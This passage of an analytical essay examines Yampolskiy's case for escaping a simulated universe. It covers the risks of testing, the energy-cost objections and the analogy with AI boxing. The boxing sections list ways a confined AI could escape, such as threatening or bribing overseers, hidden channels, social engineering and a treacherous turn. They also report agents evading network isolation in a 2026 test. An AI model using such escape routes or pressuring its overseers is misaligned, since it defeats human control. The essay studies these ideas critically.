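which is negative whenever tD is larger than K. A low p does not change the sign, so a test does not become worth running just because it will probably find nothing. Since D is the loss of everyone, even a small t may be too much. Greene notes that if physicists had found a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world, they would have needed an extreme reward to justify going ahead.

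An escape attempt would interfere with the simulation far more than measuring cosmic rays does, so t is probably higher. But the possible reward is also greater than knowledge alone, because people who got out before a shutdown would survive it. Bostrom agrees with Greene that we should probably not run a decisive test if we had one. He compares hacking the simulation to trying to cause a nuclear explosion by smashing two rocks together, which is foolish because it can't work and would be more foolish if it could.

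Greene sees a similar danger in building detailed simulations of our own, as some escape plans require. He imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who writes a program that will simulate her past life millions of times with small variations. To prevent endless simulations within simulations, the program ends any run in which the simulated Margaret decides to use it herself. Margaret would love to see the results, but if she is one of the copies, starting the program will kill her. All the Margarets have the same reasons, so if she decides to start it, the original probably did too, and she is almost certainly a copy. Greene concludes she should not run it. His warning is partly self-defeating, because if every civilisation with the technology followed it, nobody would run such simulations and we would probably be in base reality.

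Yampolskiy accepts that even preparing to escape might trigger a shutdown, and he writes that he and Bostrom have both put all of humanity at some risk by publishing. He also observes that the world is still here after many papers on the simulation hypothesis, including his own. This is weak evidence that an escape attempt would be safe. Greene exempts philosophical argument from his warning because people in base reality would argue about simulations too. Such arguments therefore do not make our history diverge from theirs, but a working exploit would.

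People also couldn't observe that a shutdown had happened. Even if every paper had carried a fifty-fifty chance of ending the world, anyone still around to check would find only papers that had done no harm. Yampolskiy partly concedes this when he suggests that a simulation could be restarted without anyone noticing.

Scott Alexander's *Don't Fear The Simulators*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, has a better reply, which answers a version of Greene's argument that appeared in the New York Times. Alexander argues that simulators who would notice as soon as we discovered them must be watching us closely, so they have probably read the New York Times and had years of warning. They could fix the flaw or make the instruments give a normal reading. They have probably also simulated many other civilisations that thought of the same tests. A real civilisation would wonder about simulations too,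 so simulators can't reasonably panic whenever a simulated one does. Alexander takes more seriously the risk that we might use too much computing power.

Greene could object that tampering spoils a research simulation, but people in base reality who ran the test would presumably find nothing, so a faked normal result would keep our history in line with theirs. Alexander's reply is therefore strong when applied to tests. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants to escape, because simulators who can foresee and neutralise an experiment can probably do the same to an exploit. The attempt would then be safe but useless. It would be most dangerous if the simulators noticed the exploit but could not easily repair the damage.

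All these predictions depend on guesses about what the simulators want. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why we should think we know anything about their aims, or even that anyone is in charge, since the computer might have formed through random fluctuations of matter. If he is right, we have no good estimate of t or of the chance that kind simulators would help us out.

### Doubts about the premise

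There may also be nothing to escape from. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza tries to show this by calculating how much energy a simulation would need. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts with a limit, derived from the physics of black holes, on how much information a region of space can contain. He then applies the minimum energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit,

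E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature at which the computer gives off its heat and k is Boltzmann's constant.

Simulating the visible universe down to the Planck length, far below anything we can measure, would take more energy than the universe contains. Simulating only the Earth at that resolution would take all the stars in a typical globular cluster, converted into energy, to load the data, and each time step would use roughly the same amount again.

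Vazza's least demanding case is an Earth with only as much detail as our experiments can detect. He sets the level of detail by high-energy neutrinos, which pass through the planet before a detector at the South Pole picks them up, so the simulators cannot leave the interior blank. Loading this version would take only about as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes, but even a black hole used as a computer would need geological ages to simulate one second.

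Eliott Edge, who suggested the monument to the simulators, and Chad Ashton Brown answered Vazza in the same journal. Edge and Brown (2026) also make their case in an article, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They object that Bostrom never assumed the simulators compute the whole planet. The simulators only have to give people consistent experiences, so they could ignore the Earth's interior and supply a neutrino reading when a physicist looks for one. They expect this to take far less computation, and cite an estimate that people process only about ten bits of information a second.

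Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard had already answered a similar argument by Bostrom, which relied on how little information our senses take in. They note that chess is hard to solve even though it has only three possible results. Likewise, the simulators might have to send each person only a few bits, but they would have to work out which bits make everyone's experiments agree. Vazza thinks the resources needed for this consistency would soon approach those needed to simulate the planet. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this without showing it, and neither side has calculated what a simulation of experience alone would require. In April 2026 Vazza (2026) joked online that he had been wrong, then added, "I stand by my take".

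Vazza's limits also apply only to simulators whose physics resembles ours, as he says. Lincoln Cannon's main objection in *Vazza overstates constraints on simulation* (2025) is that Vazza cannot know what other kinds of physics would allow.

Even so, the estimates are useful to anyone planning an escape. If Vazza is right and the simulators share our physics, they must be leaving out detail, and the schemes for overloading their machine depend on that. If their physics is different, the energy limits no longer apply, but an escaping mind would have to function in a world whose laws we can't guess. Vazza compares us to conscious beings in Pac-Man, who could never deduce that gravity or a third dimension exists. Yampolskiy can only hope that minds don't depend on any particular physics.

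The physicists Mir Faizal and Lawrence Krauss, with two colleagues, argue more broadly that no computer could simulate the universe, because some facts about it are undecidable. *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* replies that a computer can run a system without being able to decide every question about it. For example, a laptop can run Life, the grid world of the Cellticks, although no program can predict what every pattern in it will eventually do.

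Other critics think the hypothesis is empty. According to Scientific American's *Stop Asking If the Universe Is a Computer Simulation*, the question isn't scientific because there is no objective way to test it. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) calls the hypothesis apparently useless unless we find a "bug" in reality. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation* (2022) describes an experiment in which we simulate a universe and see whether its inhabitants want to simulate one too, but concedes that the outcome would not settle whether we are in a simulation. Michael Marshall's *Our universe is not just a computer simulation* (The Skeptic, October 2026) places the idea in the tradition of Plato's cave and Descartes' evil demon.

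Bostrom replies that some observations would clearly show that we are in a simulation, such as a window popping up in front of us with that message. A successful escape would show it too. But Greene points out that no observation could show that we are not in one, because the simulators could have programmed whatever we see. The search for an exit could therefore go on indefinitely, since a failed attempt can always mean that we looked in the wrong place.

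None of this refutes Yampolskiy, whose claim is conditional on our being in a simulation, but it lowers the expected benefit of looking for a way out. A reader whom Vazza persuades to lower her probability that we are in a simulation from one half to one in a thousand should expect one five-hundredth as much benefit from escape research, even if she thinks an exit would be no harder to find.

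## Whether the difficulty of boxing an AI shows that we could escape

Yampolskiy has one argument for escape that doesn't depend on finding any particular glitch. It comes from research on AI boxing, which means confining an AI to a closed environment where people can study it while it affects the outside world little or not at all. Yampolskiy points out that people in a simulation are in much the same position as a boxed AI. If we are in one, any AI that we box is inside two boxes, ours and the simulators'. His argument has five steps:

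1. No box can hold a superintelligence forever.
2. If we live in a simulation, our universe is a box.
3. We can build a superintelligence inside it.
4. When the superintelligence gets out, it will take us along.
5. So if we live in a simulation, we can escape.

Yampolskiy bases the first step on the work of researchers who mostly conclude that boxing an AI may work for a while but is not a lasting solution.

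Yampolskiy also reasons in reverse that if we cannot escape even with a superintelligence's help, then at least one box works, so boxing an AI must be possible in theory. In his own version of January 2023, he still calls this "an important theoretical result", a phrase missing from the journal's abstract.

### "Or", not "XOR"

Yampolskiy's heading for the argument is "AI Boxing XOR Escaping from the Simulation must be Possible". XOR is the logician's "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two things is true. Let B stand for "some box can hold a superintelligence forever" and E for "we can escape with an AI's help". If steps 2 to 4 are right, then

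not B → E

which is the same as saying that B or E is true. XOR adds that they cannot both be true, and nothing in the argument supports that. Our simulators might have been careless while some other civilisation built a perfect box, and then both would be true. Yampolskiy allows for this himself when he writes that escape may be impossible from an arbitrary simulation but possible from a particular one. If XOR were right, a single successful escape would prove that boxing an AI is hopeless. With a plain "or", it would prove only that one box had leaked.

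A bigger problem is that even if we can't build a box that holds an AI, it doesn't follow that no one can. The case against boxing is largely about the weaknesses of human guards and human-made computers. In Wood's examples, an AI could promise an overseer everything she wants, or warn her that it will soon talk a colleague into freeing it and will then torture her and her family. It might also find a wireless channel that its engineers didn't know about. The simulators and their hardware may not have these weaknesses.

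Yampolskiy recommends studying the known kinds of box escape for ideas we could use. His list includes social engineering, attacks on the system's resources, new physics, external causes and information that leaks in. But an AI in one of our boxes that has learned from human writing would have a big advantage over us in using most of these, because it would know how its keepers think, how their computers work and what is outside. A superintelligence that we built would run on simulated hardware and would have learned everything it knows inside the simulation, so it might have almost no facts about the outside, however well it reasoned.

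So the argument has a gap whichever way we read the first step. If it covers only boxes that humans could build, it doesn't apply to the universe, which humans didn't build. If it covers every possible box, the literature on AI boxing doesn't establish it.

### What a failed escape would tell us

The reverse argument has the same gap. If no superintelligence could leave a universe, secure boxes would be possible, but humans might still be unable to build one. The simulators might depend on physics that we don't have, on far more computing power, or on rewinding the world whenever something escaped. Yampolskiy suggests that if we worked out how they made the box secure, we could use their methods to box our own AIs. But people inside a perfectly secure box would struggle to learn how it works, because any information they gained about the simulators' machine would itself be a leak.

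We might also fail to escape because we are not in a simulation. Suppose a woman gives a 50% probability to base reality, 25% to a leaky simulation and 25% to a secure one. A superintelligence then tries to get out and fails. If it would certainly have escaped from a leaky simulation, she can rule that possibility out. Her probability for a secure simulation rises only from 25% to 33%, while her probability for base reality, where there is nothing to escape from, rises from 50% to 67%.

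The result is very different for someone as confident as Yampolskiy. Someone who starts out 98% sure that we live in a simulation, again split evenly between secure and leaky, would end up about 96% sure that we live in a secure one. So Yampolskiy could learn a good deal about boxing from the reversed argument, but most of his readers would learn much less.

This example assumes that we could recognise a failure to escape, which would be hard. The first step is only that a superintelligence gets out eventually, so one that has been trying for a thousand years might succeed the year after. Yampolskiy discusses how an escapee could prove that she had been outside. If she controlled the simulation, she could win a different lottery jackpot every week until luck was no longer a plausible explanation. But an AI might leave without giving us any such proof. If it had sent out a copy of itself,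 the original would still be running in its data centre, and we might conclude that our universe was secure.

### Whether the AI would take us along

Yampolskiy writes that an AI that can escape from a world-sized box "can help break us out as well", but that doesn't mean it will. The AI in the first step escapes regardless of what its keepers want, so we couldn't rely on it to rescue us. Yampolskiy lists escape as a possible "plan B" in case we can't control superintelligence. If the plan depends on that same superintelligence, it may well fail in that situation.

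The Egan story that Yampolskiy quotes shows what can go wrong. Daniel, who created the simulated Phites, expects them to repay him by learning enough human biology to make him immortal. Instead they make a pocket universe, pull the computer they run on into it and disappear. Daniel wakes up in hospital with burns to 60% of his body. The Phites left because they wanted room to have children, and he was burned because he was standing too close when they did. The story doesn't describe them as hating him.

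Wood thinks the outcome could depend on whether we are still trying to confine superintelligent AI as a tool or have learned to work with it. He prefers coexistence but doesn't assume it would go well, since a superintelligence could make a terrible mistake or come to see billions of humans as an obstacle to its goals. If he is right that confinement could spoil the relationship, the first step could undermine the fourth, because testing whether boxes hold means confining the AIs whose help we would later need.

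An AI that did want to help could leave first and come back for us. Yampolskiy argues that breaking into a simulation should be considerably easier than breaking out, because someone outside has more knowledge and resources. He also describes simulation capture, a method he takes from Scott Alexander, in which an AI runs a million exact copies of a person's mind. If identical minds share a single stream of consciousness, as Alexander supposes they might, that person now exists in all the copies as well as in her original body. The AI then makes the copies' experiences slightly different from the original's, and 99.9999% of her is in the AI's simulation. If the AI were running the copies on a machine in base reality, she would have left our world without anyone having to move her.

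That view of consciousness is highly speculative. Even if it is correct, the plan would leave one version of the woman here, and she would say that she hadn't gone anywhere.

### The intelligence gap

Chace, who interviewed Yampolskiy on a podcast, doubts that a boxed AI's situation is parallel to ours. A boxed superintelligence would be much smarter than its keepers, while our simulators are presumably much smarter than we are. He expects the AI to plead, cajole and threaten very convincingly. We don't seem able to do the same, since pleading with the simulators has had no visible effect.

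Yampolskiy concedes in the paper that a higher intelligence may be able to box a lower one but not the other way round. If so, we could not permanently box a superintelligence, but smarter-than-human simulators could make their software "human-proof". This removes the support for the first step as it stands and leaves only the narrower claim that no box can hold a mind much smarter than whoever built and guards it.

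Yampolskiy answers that the gap might close. I. J. Good, a mathematician, argued in 1965, in a passage that Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity*, that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one. Yampolskiy thinks that such an intelligence explosion might eventually make our AI more intelligent than the simulators. He is most hopeful about simulations whose builders prepared only for inhabitants no more intelligent than humans. Wood takes a similar view. He notes that people generally expect AIs to escape our boxes and humans to stay in the simulators', and that they usually cite the difference in intelligence. He asks whether that difference is "set in stone for all time".

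The stories that Yampolskiy collects suggest that speed could help close the gap between simulated minds and their simulators. In Yudkowsky's, humans spend half a billion years on an escape that takes three days by the simulators' clock. In Egan's, the human simulators have six atomic physicists and the simulated Phites have about a thousand times as many. Within hours, the humans can no longer follow what the Phites are doing. If our world runs much faster than base reality, our AI would have a long time to think between the simulators' checks.

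But the simulators could probably match our AI if they wanted to. A computer that can run our whole world with a superintelligence in it has enough power to run that superintelligence alone. The simulators could copy our AI, give the copy more computing power and set it to guard the exit. They would then have to control the guard, so they would face the boxing problem themselves. That gives us some hope of escape, though a guard that turned on its owners would have no obvious reason to let us out.

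The simulators could also intervene earlier, at the third step. In Yudkowsky's story, every AI that the humans try to build melts down. Yampolskiy notes that our escape would look to the simulators like a treacherous turn, the AI safety term for when an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on its keepers. He also quotes Chalmers's suggestion that only extremely risk-averse populations, which worry about simulated people escaping and taking over, may survive their own dangerous technologies. Such simulators would know the case against boxing at least as well as we do. The stronger that case is, the more reason they have to stop us from building a superintelligence at all.

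Nobody has visibly stopped us from developing AI. We would expect this if we live in base reality or if the simulators are careless, but also if they want us to succeed. Chace speculates that our simulation may exist to find the best way of creating superintelligence. Simulators with that purpose would let us complete the third step, but they would have known from the start that their box had to contain a superintelligence. Yampolskiy admits that the simulators may have anticipated advanced AI and designed the simulation accordingly.

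### A box with nothing going in

A LessWrong commenter raised a separate objection when the journal version came out. People build AI boxes to get something useful from the AI, so they let information pass in and out. The commenter doubts that these boxes would contain an AI, but says nobody has considered a box with no input or feedback from the real world. Our universe, if someone is simulating it, seems closer to that second kind of box, since it is fairly consistent and shows no sign of continuing interference.

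This objection would hold even if our AI were smarter than the simulators. Intelligence helps a prisoner who can talk to the guards or study the lock, but it helps much less if the prisoner can do neither.

Chalmers had already proposed something close to such a box in a talk, so the commenter is wrong that nobody had thought of one. *the leakproof singularity* (2009) lists his rules: create AI in simulated worlds, with no red pills and no external input, and go slowly. People could watch the AIs, but the AIs must not be able to tell how the watchers reacted, or they might learn to manipulate the watchers into opening the box. By the time Chalmers wrote up his ideas in *The Singularity*, he had become more pessimistic. He judged it almost certainly impossible to confine a superintelligence to a virtual world, and wrote that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will."

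A box of this kind still lets information out, because people are watching. In a later book, which Yampolskiy quotes, Chalmers notes that simulated beings might suspect that they are simulated and try to work out the nature of their simulation, even if we never communicated with them. They could then address a message to whoever might be watching. A superintelligence might write a very persuasive message, but it wouldn't know the watchers' language or see whether they had read it. An AI that we asked to plead for us would face the same difficulties.

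Evidence from real AI systems bears mainly on the leakier kind of box. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the AI evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents were not superintelligent, so the case is good evidence that boxes built by humans can fail against AI much less capable than the argument's first step assumes. But the test ran on machines connected to other machines, and the agents had learned a great deal about such systems, so the case doesn't show whether anything could leave a world with no connections to exploit.

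We don't know whether ours is such a world. If the simulators made it for research or entertainment, they presumably watch it, so a superintelligence might have someone to persuade. If the world is both sealed and unwatched, even a superintelligence could escape only through a flaw in the code or hardware that it could reach from inside.
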